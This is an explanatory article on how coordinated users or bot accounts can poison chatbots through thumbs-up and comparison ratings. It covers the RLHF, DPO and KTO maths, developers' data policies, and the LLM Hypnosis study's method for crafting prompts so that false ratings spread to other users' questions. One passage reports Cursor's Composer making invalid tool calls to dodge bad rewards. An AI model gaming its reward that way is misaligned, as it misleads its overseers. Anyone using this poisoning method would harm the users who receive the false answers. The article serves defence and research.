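# How coordinated users or bots can manipulate a chatbot through its ratings, and how to prevent it

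## How user ratings change a chatbot

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a large language model, a program that writes an answer one piece of text at a time, choosing each piece according to probabilities. Those probabilities are determined by the model's parameters, billions of numbers that are adjusted during training. Developers first train the model on large amounts of text, then usually train it further on human judgements of its answers. Some of those judgements come from ordinary users, who click a thumbs-up or choose the better of two answers while using the product.

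A group of people, or one person running many automated accounts (bots), can ask a chatbot the same question in many wordings and rate the answers dishonestly, hoping that a later version will give everyone the answer the manipulators want. Whether this works depends on how the developer uses the ratings.

### What a rating leaves behind

A preference rating is a user's judgement of an answer. Chatbots collect ratings in three common forms, and each produces a slightly different record.

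| Form | Answers in the record | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs | One | Up or down |
| Regenerate-and-compare: the user asks for a second answer to the same prompt | Two, shown one after the other | Second answer better, the same or worse |
| Side by side: the chatbot shows two answers at once | Two, shown together | The answer the user chose |

Every record also holds the prompt (what the user typed) and, at least at first, the account that sent the rating. Google's *Feedback*, the policy for its AI Studio product, also lists the conversation history, uploaded files, written comments, and the model and settings that produced the answer. OpenAI may train on the whole conversation around a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

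The account field is very important for defending against manipulation, but it may be removed before the ratings are used. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says the company cuts the link between feedback and user ID before it uses the feedback. This helps protect privacy, but a team that receives ratings with no account attached can't count how many came from one person. Someone has to count them before the link is cut, or replace the user ID with a pseudonymous code.

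*Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) documented all three forms of rating in ChatGPT: thumbs and regenerate-and-compare in May 2023, and side-by-side choices by May 2024. Of the 526 ChatGPT users surveyed, 76.0% said they had used the thumbs and 62.9% said they had rated a regenerated answer. The survey targeted people who give feedback, so these shares are surely higher than among all users.

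Even honest ratings can be worthless. In the OpenAI forum thread *Extend*, a user complained that ChatGPT asked whether a regenerated answer was better or worse when the first "answer" had been a server error. The user had nothing to compare, but any click would have produced a normal-looking record. The interfaces also keep changing, so anyone protecting such a system should check which buttons it has now. In *Where are options for choosing better answers in ChatGPT?*, for example, another user reported that regenerating an answer had begun to erase the earlier one.

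### Training through a reward model

Preference training makes a model more likely to give answers that people rated well and less likely to give answers they rated badly. The older method puts an extra model between the ratings and the chatbot.

The developer first collects comparisons: a prompt, two answers, and a note of which one a person preferred. For the first ChatGPT, OpenAI had its own "AI trainers" rank the answers, not users. The developer then trains a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number predicting how well people would like that answer. Nobody ever states such a number, so the developer needs a rule connecting scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which goes back to a 1952 paper on paired comparisons:

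$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the difference in scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%.

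Training then adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the loss, the quantity to minimise, as the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the answer the rater chose and $y_l$ the one the rater rejected.

Under this loss, a rating has more effect when the reward model assigned that choice a lower probability. Suppose the reward model scores a true answer one point above a false one. A rater who picks the true answer pushes the two scores apart with a strength of 0.27, while a rater who picks the false answer pushes them together with a strength of 0.73. So when the reward model already favors the true answer by this margin, one dishonest rating has nearly three times the effect of one honest rating.

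In the last stage the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) shifts the chatbot toward answers with high scores. Rafailov and colleagues give the objective as

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the chatbot under training, with parameters $\theta$, answers $x$ with $y$; $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this stage; and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and answers. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and is zero when they are the same. The constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving. A small $\beta$ lets ratings change the model a lot.

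Companies use ratings in different ways. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of a chatbot in commercial use, lists thumbs-up, thumbs-down and "love" reactions among the user signals its developers tried. They used preference models (called reward models here) for rejection sampling on user traffic, in which the system writes several candidate answers and keeps the best-scoring ones as training examples. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a weighted mix of several signals, one of which is the reward model's score. In April 2025, the company added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the mix in an update it soon withdrew. The weight given to user ratings limits how much dishonest ratings can change the chatbot, and outsiders rarely know that weight.

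### Training directly on the ratings

DPO, direct preference optimisation, leaves out the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution: the best chatbot for a given score function multiplies each old probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that the total is 1. Turned around, this expresses the score through the chatbot's own probabilities:

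$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The rescaling term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Since Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, $Z(x)$ drops out. Write $g(y)$ for the logarithm in the first term, which is how much the log-probability of answer $y$ has risen since before training. What remains is a loss on the chatbot itself:

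$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, g(y_w) - \beta\, g(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

$D$ is the collection of rated pairs, over which $\mathbb{E}$ now averages, $\log$ is the natural logarithm, and the other symbols keep their meanings. The loss falls when training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), training without a separate reward model is simpler to implement and more stable. However, a defender can no longer inspect that model for signs of manipulation before the chatbot changes, but can still compute the score implied by the formula from the old and new versions of the chatbot.

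DPO needs pairs, and a thumbs-up comes with no rejected partner. KTO, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, works on single answers marked good or bad. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, borrowed its shape from Kahneman and Tversky's finding that people judge gains and losses against a reference point:

$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big]$$

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta(g(y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if the user marked } y \text{ good} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - g(y))\big) & \text{if the user marked } y \text{ bad} \end{cases}$$

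- $g(y)$, as in DPO, is how much the answer's log-probability has risen since before training.
- $z_0$ is the reference point, the KL divergence between the new and old models over all the answers they might give. In practice the software estimates it roughly from the other examples in the same small batch.
- $v$ is the value of the answer to the user, and $\beta$ now sets how quickly that value levels off.
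- $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are weights for good ("desirable") and bad ("undesirable") answers, and $\lambda_y$ is whichever of them applies. It stands in front only to keep the loss from going negative.

Ethayarajh and colleagues advise giving more weight to the scarcer label. With ten bad ratings for every good one, they would set the weight on bad ratings, $\lambda_U$, to 1 and the weight on good ratings, $\lambda_D$, between 10 and 15. Each false thumbs-up would then count at least ten times as much as a thumbs-down. If bad ratings outnumbered good ones by less, the extra weight would be proportionally smaller.

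In the KTO paper's experiments, KTO matched or outperformed DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one experiment with the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, keeping only one answer per prompt cut the data by 72%, and KTO still outperformed DPO. Thumbs ratings are cheaper and more plentiful than comparisons, so developers have good reason to train on them.

### One rating, worked through

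Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether the Arden kettle, an invented product, switches itself off when it boils dry. The kettle does not. For simplicity, assume the chatbot can give only two answers, "no" (true) with a probability of 80% and "yes" (false) with a probability of 20%. The user sees both answers side by side and dishonestly chooses "yes".

Before training, the new model and the frozen copy are identical, so $g$ is 0 for both answers and the predicted chance that a rater prefers "yes" is $\sigma(0)$, or 50%. Rafailov and colleagues show that the update raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a strength of $\beta$ times the probability the formula gave to the opposite choice. With $\beta = 0.1$, the strength is $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$. If the model consists of two adjustable numbers, one for each answer, and training takes one step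 of size 1, the probability of "yes" rises from 20% to 21.6%. An honest choice of "no" would have lowered it to 18.4%. Under KTO with equal weights, a thumbs-up on "yes" alone raises it to 20.6%.

A real model has billions of parameters and is trained in much smaller steps. In such a model, the DPO loss controls only the gap in likelihood between the two answers, so both can become less likely as long as the rejected one falls further. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that under KTO, too, overly large training steps can make both good and bad answers less likely.

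Each rating changes the model only slightly, but ratings that favour the same answer add up. If a share $p$ of all ratings on this pair favour "yes" and DPO runs until its loss can fall no further, the odds of "yes" against "no" end at their old value times $(p/(1-p))^{1/\beta}$. For $p = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 58, and the probability of "yes" rises from 20% to 94%. If every rater chooses "yes", the probability keeps rising towards 100% as training continues. This can happen when a campaign words its questions oddly, because it may well supply the only ratings those exact prompts ever get. Developers normally stop training far earlier, often after a single pass through the data, so these figures show the direction of the change but don't predict its size.

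### Why one user's rating can reach everyone

A rating doesn't immediately change the model, and other users' answers stay the same until the developer trains on the stored ratings and releases the result. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about its first year, which leaves weeks or months for somebody to inspect the ratings. That period could shrink. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes a research system that can adjust its model after every 64 choices, although a simulated rater made those choices.

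Once the new version is released, everyone who uses it shares the same parameters. Rating answers to one question can also change the answers to similar questions, because the same parameters produce both. Developers want this because it lets a few thousand ratings improve answers to prompts no rater saw. But it also means that someone who rates answers to many rewordings of the kettle question might change the answer a stranger gets when asking it plainly.

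Two other kinds of change can look the same to the user. If a user tells the chatbot that the kettle does switch itself off, the chatbot may agree for the rest of that conversation because it rereads the earlier messages before each answer. The model's parameters don't change, and a new conversation starts without those messages. A memory feature stores notes about one user and adds them to that user's later conversations. OpenAI's *Data controls FAQ* shows that ChatGPT has separate settings for memory and training, with the training setting called "Improve the model for everyone". A screenshot of a chatbot repeating a falsehood is therefore weak evidence that training caused it. To show that training is responsible, an investigator would at least have to get the falsehood from a new account with no memory and find that the previous version of the model did not produce it.

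### Feedback poisoning, rating campaigns and Sybil accounts

Feedback poisoning means submitting dishonest ratings so that training on them changes the model as the attacker wants. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), an experimental study from MIT, describes an attacker who controls the prompt and the rating but not the answer, which the model always writes. In older attacks on training data, by contrast, the attacker could write the bad example themselves.

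Ratings count as manipulation only if they are dishonest. If a thousand people really dislike an answer and mark it down, they are using the button as intended, even if one of them asked the others to join in. But the record of prompt, answer, label and account looks the same whether the ratings are honest or not.

A rating campaign is feedback poisoning by several people or accounts acting together, or by one operator running many accounts. Its target question is the ordinary question whose answer the campaign is meant to change for other users. In the kettle example, the target question is the one a customer would ask, not the strange wordings the campaigners used to collect ratings.

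Sybil accounts are accounts that one person or group controls but presents as independent users. The term comes from computer networking. *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper by Douceur, defined the attack as "the forging of multiple identities". The paper was about peer-to-peer systems, which guard against dishonest participants by giving the same job to several machines. This works only if the machines are independent. One participant posing as a hundred can defeat the safeguard, and can distort an average of user ratings in the same way.

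Douceur argued that without a central authority to vouch for identities, people can always forge them, except under unrealistic assumptions. A chatbot company has more control than the networks he studied, because it issues the accounts and can decide what new users must show before their ratings count. An email address doesn't show that each account belongs to a different person, since one person can have many addresses.

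## Identifying which ratings can reach the model

To defend a chatbot against a rating campaign, a team first has to know which ratings can change the model. A thumbs-down might go into a training run, a chart for managers or a queue that nobody reads. Large products often have several rating buttons, and ratings from one button can go to more than one of these places.

The team can trace the routes between the ratings and the model in both directions. It follows the ratings from each button in the interface through storage, filtering and sampling to everyone who receives them. It also works backwards from a training run, listing every dataset and reward model that went into the run and checking where each came from. If user ratings turn up in a run that the first search didn't lead to, the first search missed a route. Staff can also send labelled test ratings from the company's own accounts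 and see where they end up, as long as someone removes them before training.

Ratings can also affect a chatbot without serving as training data. Before releasing a model, OpenAI tries it on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. The results help OpenAI decide whether to release the model to everyone. A campaign couldn't use this test to insert a falsehood, because the model is already trained. But if enough of the campaign's accounts were in the test group, they could improve the test results of a model that earlier false ratings had already changed.

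Human reviewers are another indirect route. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, reviewers judge whether Gemini's answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. If ratings influence which conversations reviewers see, a campaign can influence which answers they rewrite. A developer that deletes false ratings but keeps a reward model trained on them may also pass their effect on to the next chatbot.

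### Five questions about each route

The table applies the same five questions to two invented designs at opposite extremes. In one, staff use ratings only to find possible faults. In the other, software turns ratings into training data and retrains the chatbot frequently. Real products often fall between them.

| Question | Ratings help staff find faults | Ratings feed automatic retraining |
|---|---|---|
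| Who can submit? | Any user. A false rating mainly wastes staff time. | Any user. A false rating becomes training data unless a filter stops it. |
| Do people review the data? | Yes. Staff read the conversation and check the answer before changing anything. | Rarely. Staff see totals and test results but few single ratings. |
| What share is sampled? | A small share, because staff have limited time. | All or most of the ratings that pass the filters. |
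| How much weight do ratings get? | None directly. Only the correction that staff write enters training. | A fixed weight in the reward or the training loss. |
| How soon does the model change? | At the next planned update, weeks or months later. | Within hours or days. |

Sampling protects these designs to different degrees. Suppose a chatbot receives a million ratings in a month, including 200 honest ratings of answers about the invented Arden kettle and 2,000 from a campaign on the same topic. A random 1% sample would contain about 20 of the campaign's ratings among 10,000, and staff reading it might not notice them. But if the same sample went into training, the campaign would still supply about 91% of the ratings on that topic, because random sampling removes honest and dishonest ratings in equal proportion.

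Staff looking for faults may start with the topics that draw the most complaints rather than sample at random, and 2,000 complaints about one kettle would then go to the top of the list. This gives staff a chance to catch the campaign, but it also lets its organizers choose what staff work on. A reviewer who doesn't know the kettle might believe the complaints and "correct" a true answer, so reviewers should check the manufacturer's instructions before deciding which answer is right.

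The weight given to user ratings can also be misleading. If ratings make up 5% of the total reward, they will have little effect when the other signals score the true answer much higher. But on a question about an obscure product, the other signals may score the true and false answers the same, and the ratings alone then determine which becomes more likely. A defender therefore needs to know both the overall weight and what the other signals reward on the questions a campaign might target.

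### What developers say about ratings

OpenAI has said that it trained on thumbs ratings in April 2025. Most other public statements about chatbots describe only what a company *may* do with ratings, which is weaker evidence that ratings reach the model. The table below draws on the companies' help pages and privacy terms. These include Google's *What happens when you send feedback*, which covers its research assistant Gemini Notebook, and a page by xAI (2025), the maker of the chatbot Grok. The xAI page dates from May 2025, so the company may have changed its practice since.

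| Company | Ratings from personal accounts | Ratings from business accounts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May train on the whole conversation, even after the user opts out of training | Doesn't train on business data unless the organisation opts in |
| Anthropic | May train on the feedback; stores the whole conversation for up to 5 years | May train on the conversation |
| Google | Uses feedback to develop "machine-learning technologies"; keeps reviewed feedback for up to 3 years | In Gemini Notebook, doesn't review Workspace users' chats or train on them, even after a rating |
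| xAI | May train on the feedback, even after the user opts out | Doesn't train on business content; doesn't mention ratings |

Rating an answer can make a conversation available for training when it would otherwise have been excluded. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* lists sending material through the thumbs button as a ground for using it, separate from the user's general permission. Google also uses feedback from people who have turned off its Keep Activity setting, along with context that can include their last 24 hours of chats.

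So a defender can't assume that accounts that opted out of training are harmless. They may even be harder to check, because if the developer keeps only their rated conversations, it has little ordinary activity to compare them with. Anthropic says it doesn't combine feedback with a user's other conversations, which could hide that an account does nothing except rate answers about one kettle.

Business accounts are probably harder to create in large numbers, since an organisation usually pays for them, but manipulated ratings can still reach the model through them. Anthropic doesn't train on business conversations by default but may do so when a user rates one. The owner of a Team or Enterprise plan can turn off rating for the whole organisation. OpenAI lets its business customers choose to share feedback, which it then uses to evaluate and train future models. A campaign that reached the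 evaluation data might weaken the tests meant to detect it.

Defences that count ratings per account can't restrain visitors who are able to rate answers without logging in. According to xAI, some people outside the EU and UK who use Grok without logging in can't opt out of training, but the company doesn't say whether they can rate answers.

Meta's statements are vaguer. The company regularly adds people's interactions with its AI features to its training data, and it lists "human ratings" among the labels this data may carry. Those ratings could come from users, paid workers or both. On a page about chats in which its AI answers for a business, Meta says feedback may be used to improve its AI. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) reports that Facebook's revised privacy policy also covers collecting feedback given to its AI, but this doesn't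 prove that the company trains on that feedback.

### When behaviour counts as a rating

Some products learn from what users do, so a defender who only looks for rating buttons will miss one way users can influence the model. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, trains its coding model Composer on how users respond to it as they work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from conversations with the current model, turns users' responses into rewards and uses them to adjust the model. The company then tests the new version and releases it if the results are good.

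The whole cycle takes about five hours, which would allow 144 versions in 30 days if run continuously. An attacker could see within hours whether a campaign was working and change it if not, while staff would have very little time to inspect the data. Fast updates also let the defender replace a damaged model sooner.

Jackson and colleagues report that the training signal is noisy and that the model improves only with large batches of data, so a single dishonest user probably has little effect. But they are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or kinds of work. Each version would learn from fewer people, so a campaign of the same size would make up a larger share of them.

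They argue in the post that live training makes cheating by the *model* easier to catch, because people who need working code won't put up with a model that only appears to help. This is a good argument when users are honest, but a campaigner doesn't need working code and can accept a bad edit on purpose. They don't discuss dishonest users or per-account limits.

Cursor originally discarded training examples in which its model, Composer, made an invalid tool call, meaning a faulty request to read a file or run a command. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a bad reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. A defender should check what the filters discard as well as what they let through. If a filter discards honest complaints about an answer, for example, false praise for that answer will count for more.

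*A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, from the reinforcement-learning software project RLinf, describes an even simpler design. The software records a success when a user presses Tab to accept a code suggestion, and a failure when the user does something else or waits more than ten seconds. These records train the model directly, without a reward model. Every suggestion produces a label, so the developer gets far more data than a thumbs button would provide. But the developer knows less about what each label means, because a failure may only mean that the user stopped to think.

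### What developers do not disclose

An outsider can't fill in the five-question table for any of the big chatbots from the developers' pages. On those pages, the developers don't say what share of user ratings enters training, how much weight those ratings get, how many ratings one account can contribute, or whether anyone screens for groups of accounts acting together. OpenAI explained what caused the problem with its April 2025 update in unusual detail, but gave no number for the weight of the thumbs signal. Google says trained teams review feedback, but they may not check each rating before it can influence a model.

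This secrecy is part of a wider pattern. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their models. The average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, although the researchers had also changed the questions and added companies. Training data and usage data were among the least disclosed topics.

One question in the index is which five sources supplied the most product usage data for the model. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* lists the answer as "Not disclosed" and scores it 0. For Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, researchers found a passage in the company's privacy policy about using thumbs ratings to improve its service, but they also gave a 0 because the passage didn't directly answer the question. Even a full answer would only have named the products that supplied the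 data, so a developer could earn the point without revealing how much ratings influence the model.

Developers have a reason to keep some of this private, since an attacker could use an exact limit to plan a campaign. But a company could say that it limits ratings per account without publishing the limit, and could show an auditor the details in confidence. Someone judging a system from outside should ask for that access, because a privacy policy mostly describes what the company is allowed to do.

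### Who might run a campaign, and why

Sellers have a motive to manipulate ratings, because a chatbot's recommendation can bring in customers. Some already try to influence chatbots through posts on other sites, which doesn't require ratings. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reported complaints from the moderators of a Reddit community that peptide and hormone-therapy companies were secretly doing this. A dishonest kettle maker could pay people to rate answers for months. Answers about its kettles would be an easy target, since few honest users rate answers about any one kettle.

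Political actors might want a chatbot to favour a candidate or repeat a false account of an event. BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* names mass propaganda as a possible use of blog posts written to influence chatbots, and propagandists would have the same motive to manipulate ratings. A well-known political question probably attracts many honest ratings, which makes it harder to dominate than the kettle question. Questions about a little-known local candidate would have fewer honest ratings to protect them.

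A rival kettle maker might give low ratings to true answers that favour Arden, and a rival AI developer might try to make the whole chatbot worse. Both are plausible, but there is less evidence of attacks by rivals than by sellers.

Pranksters and protesters may not care which answer changes. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who hope to make chatbots useless. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), a Reddit group devoted to poisoning AI data had 46,000 followers within about eight months. Such groups once used online posts to get a search engine's AI summary to claim falsely that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A group with that many followers could also rate answers. Pranksters may expose their own campaign because they want people to see the result, while a seller would have good reason to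 hide one.

Some users might organise because they are attached to a model. When OpenAI announced GPT-5 in August 2025 and planned to retire GPT-4o, users protested, and within days the company agreed to keep the older model for paying customers. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI would also watch how many people used GPT-4o before deciding when to retire it. If these users tried to bring GPT-4o back by marking down GPT-5 answers they thought were good, that would be feedback poisoning.

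### Known incidents

The best-known case of users turning a chatbot against its developer didn't involve ratings. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and took it offline within a day, after users got it to post racist and antisemitic messages. Some came from a feature that made Tay repeat whatever a user typed, but Tay composed others itself. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, apologised and said that some users had coordinated an attack that exploited a weakness the company had overlooked.

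Tay's users changed its behaviour by talking to it, so this wasn't feedback poisoning. It is unclear how much Tay learned and how much it only repeated. But the case shows how quickly strangers can organise against a public chatbot for fun. Conversations can still influence later models, though more slowly. Stanford HAI's *Be careful what you tell your AI chatbot* describes a study of privacy policies that found six leading US companies feed users' inputs back into their models.

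More recent evidence suggests that people use bots to flood systems that ask for public input. In October, Sarwar (2026) reported in *AI bots are now trying to sabotage public health policies* that researchers had found large-scale automated interference in a formal public health consultation, which they called the first documented case of its kind. Like a rating button, a consultation invites submissions from many people the organiser doesn't know. But it has no training step, so a chatbot developer can't use this case to estimate how many false ratings would get past its filters or change its model.

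A limited search found no confirmed rating campaign against a production chatbot. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because outsiders can rarely trace a chatbot's false statement to ratings, and a developer that did so might have little reason to announce it.

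## How a rating campaign changes the model's answers

Two things seem to protect a chatbot from dishonest ratings. Users can't write the answers they rate, so a campaigner can praise the false answer about the Arden kettle only if the chatbot gives it. Each rating also applies to one prompt, so training on it might change the answer to that prompt without changing the answers other users get.

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel and colleagues found a way around both obstacles. A campaigner can put the false claim in the prompt, leave it to chance whether the model repeats the claim or answers normally, and give the false answer a thumbs-up and the normal answer a thumbs-down. After training on such ratings, the models in the study gave the false answer more often, even when the prompt did not contain the claim.

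### What the prompt has to do

For this to work, the prompt must resemble the target question, and the model must give the false answer to that prompt fairly often but not every time.

The rated prompt's resemblance to the target question matters because other users are unlikely to type the rated prompt itself. The rating helps the attacker only if it also changes the model's answer to the target question. In one version of the attack, Hilel and colleagues therefore included the target question in the rated prompt.

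The model must give the false answer fairly often, because otherwise the campaigner has nothing to praise. A thumbs-down on the true answer makes that answer less likely, but it doesn't determine what replaces it. On a poster about the study, Hilel and colleagues report that Zephyr-7B gave the false answer to this kind of prompt 68% of the time, Qwen 2.5 47% and GPT-5 43%. So the prompts also worked on a commercial model, although the researchers didn't train GPT-5 on the resulting ratings.

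A prompt works poorly for the campaigner if it always produces the false answer. It gives the campaigner something to praise on every attempt, but praise for an answer that was already certain has almost no effect on the model, as the KTO loss shows.

### Why a guaranteed answer teaches the model nothing

Suppose again that the model can give only two answers, one true and one false. Let $p$ be the probability that it gives the false answer to the campaigner's prompt. Let $f(x)$ be the log-odds of the false answer on a prompt $x$, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the false answer's probability to the true answer's. The campaign's goal is to raise $f$ on the target question.

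At the start of KTO training, with equal weights on good and bad ratings, each rating pushes the log-probability of the rated answer up or down with a strength of $\beta/4$. How far this moves $f$ depends on how likely the answer already was. A thumbs-up on the false answer moves $f$ in proportion to $1-p$, so it does less when the false answer was already likely. A thumbs-down on the true answer moves $f$ in proportion to $p$. Since the false answer appears with probability $p$ and the true one with probability $1-p$, the average push from one rating is

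$$\frac{\beta}{4}\big[\,p(1-p) + (1-p)p\,\big] = \frac{\beta}{2}\,p(1-p)$$

The product $p(1-p)$ is largest, at 0.25, when the model gives each answer half the time. If the false answer appears 99% or 1% of the time, the product is about 0.01, so the average rating changes the model roughly 25 times less. If the model always gives the false answer, a thumbs-up has no effect because the answer's probability is already 1.

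The effect on the target question follows from the same calculation. If training takes a small step of size $\eta$, the log-odds there change by about

$$\Delta f(x_t) \approx \eta\,\frac{\beta}{2}\,p(1-p)\;\nabla f(x_a)\cdot\nabla f(x_t)$$

where $x_a$ is the campaigner's prompt and $x_t$ is the target question. The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ is a list with one entry for each parameter, giving how fast $f(x)$ rises as that parameter increases. The dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The total is large when the same changes to the parameters would favour the false answer on both prompts, and this is what resemblance means here. Two prompts can look quite different to a person and still resemble each other in this sense.

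The push never reaches zero, because real answers contain many words and a model can phrase one claim in many ways. But a campaign whose prompts simply order the model to state a falsehood should achieve much less than you would expect from its number of thumbs-ups. A defender who finds a suspicious prompt can run it many times and count how often the false answer appears. For the three models on the poster, $p(1-p)$ is about 0.22 or higher, close to the maximum.

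### How the researchers tested it

Hilel and colleagues used KTO to train open models with about 7 billion parameters, mainly Zephyr-7B-beta. They usually trained on 2,000 ratings, 10% of them poisoned. The ordinary ratings came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers. Some runs used more ratings, sometimes 5,000 or more, and larger poisoned shares. To save computing power, they used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. A typical run took less than an hour on one H100, a high-end AI chip.

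They tried to teach the models three kinds of false or harmful material:

- **Invented facts.** The main example was an African jungle animal named Wag. A dog-walking app has the same name, so the model had a sensible answer to give instead.
- **False financial news.** One story claimed that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, had fallen 9% in a day. Another reported an emergency rise in US interest rates.
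- **Insecure code.** The model was meant to write Python code that contacts a website without checking its security certificate, which would let a criminal impersonate the site.

Hilel and colleagues simulated the rating logs and did not test a live chatbot. A program combined prompts with answers from prepared files and labelled them good or bad by a fixed rule. Nobody had to create an account or get past a company's abuse checks. The researchers acknowledge that developers' private filters may already reduce the danger.

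Part of the paper's appendix also describes pairing false statements directly with the plain question about the animal and marking them as good. A real user could rarely create such a pair, because the model would have to answer the plain question with the false statement. Anyone repeating the experiment should therefore use only answers that the model wrote in response to the campaigner's prompts.

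### Strong multiple-choice results, weaker open-ended ones

The researchers tested the trained models in two ways. In the multiple-choice test, software gave the model a false statement and a normal one and recorded which one the model chose. In the open-ended test, the model answered a question in its own words, as it would for a user. The two tests gave very different results for facts and news, but not for code.

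| Material | Multiple choice, before training | Multiple choice, after | Open-ended, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 5% | 51% or 65%, depending on the set-up | 16% at most, with 5,000 of 10,000 ratings poisoned |
| False financial news | 34% | About 81% | 8% |
| Insecure code | 0–3% | 53% | 60% |

The 8% figure for news comes from the poster by Hilel and colleagues, which also gives slightly different figures for two other cells: 86.7% for news in multiple choice and 11% for invented facts in open-ended answers.

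A model choosing at random between two options would pick the false statement half the time, so at 51% the model no longer favoured the normal statement but had not clearly come to favour the false one. The rise from 5% is still large. The 65% score, from prompts that included the target question, is better evidence that the model had learned the falsehood. For news, the model already chose the false story about a third of the time before training, perhaps because it had no information about recent events.

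The wording of the options may also have affected the scores. In one sample question, the false option makes a claim about the invented animal and the other option denies it. A model that had learned to prefer claims about the animal over denials would pick the false option even if it had not learned that specific claim. A fairer test would also offer other false claims about the animal that never appeared in training.

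The multiple-choice code test had three options, so 53% is well above the one-third expected from random choice. That run used 5,000 ratings, of which 2,000 (40%) were poisoned. Hilel and colleagues write that a few hundred poisoned ratings are enough to shift a model's behaviour, but this result doesn't show that so few would make it prefer insecure code.

The open-ended results matter more to someone asking about the kettle, because people normally ask a chatbot a question without giving it two answers to choose from. A model can choose a false answer when it is offered one and still not produce it unprompted. Even when a campaign supplied half of all the ratings, an invented fact appeared in only about one answer in six.

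Even that figure may be too high. GPT-4o judged the open-ended answers. It gave each one a score from 0 to 1 for repeating the false claims and another for subtler signs of influence. The researchers combined them as

$$\text{poison score} = 0.7 \times \text{explicit} + 0.3 \times \text{subtle}$$

and counted an answer as poisoned if the total was at least 0.4. Subtle influence alone can contribute at most 0.3, so an answer also had to repeat the false claims to some degree. But GPT-4o's instructions were to treat any claim that an invented thing was real as poison. Language models sometimes make up details about things they have never heard of, and an untrained model that did so could fail this test as well. The 16% therefore needs to be compared with the untrained model's score on the same test.

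For the open-ended test, the researchers also used a learning rate (step size) one-fifth as large and made three passes through the data instead of one. They did this to stop KTO from making the model collapse, which suggests that the multiple-choice settings might have damaged its ability to write normal answers. The two columns of results therefore come from differently trained models. The open-ended settings are more realistic because a developer would be unlikely to release a model that had visibly collapsed.

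Insecure code is the exception, with 60% of open-ended answers affected. Software detected the missing certificate check directly, so this result depends less on GPT-4o's judgment. The model may have learned the habit easily because it could already write code with or without the check and only had to produce the insecure version more often, whereas the invented animal required new information. The kettle question may be closer to the code case, since "yes" and "no" are both easy answers for a model with little information about the product. This explanation is a guess, because the researchers tested only one security flaw.

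Scores on TinyMMLU, a short version of a widely used exam for language models, stayed about the same as the researchers added poisoned ratings. A developer who checked only general ability would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

### Ready-made pairs from regenerate-and-compare

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. Regenerate-and-compare lets a campaigner create such a pair by requesting a second answer and marking the false one as better, so nobody has to find a matching answer.

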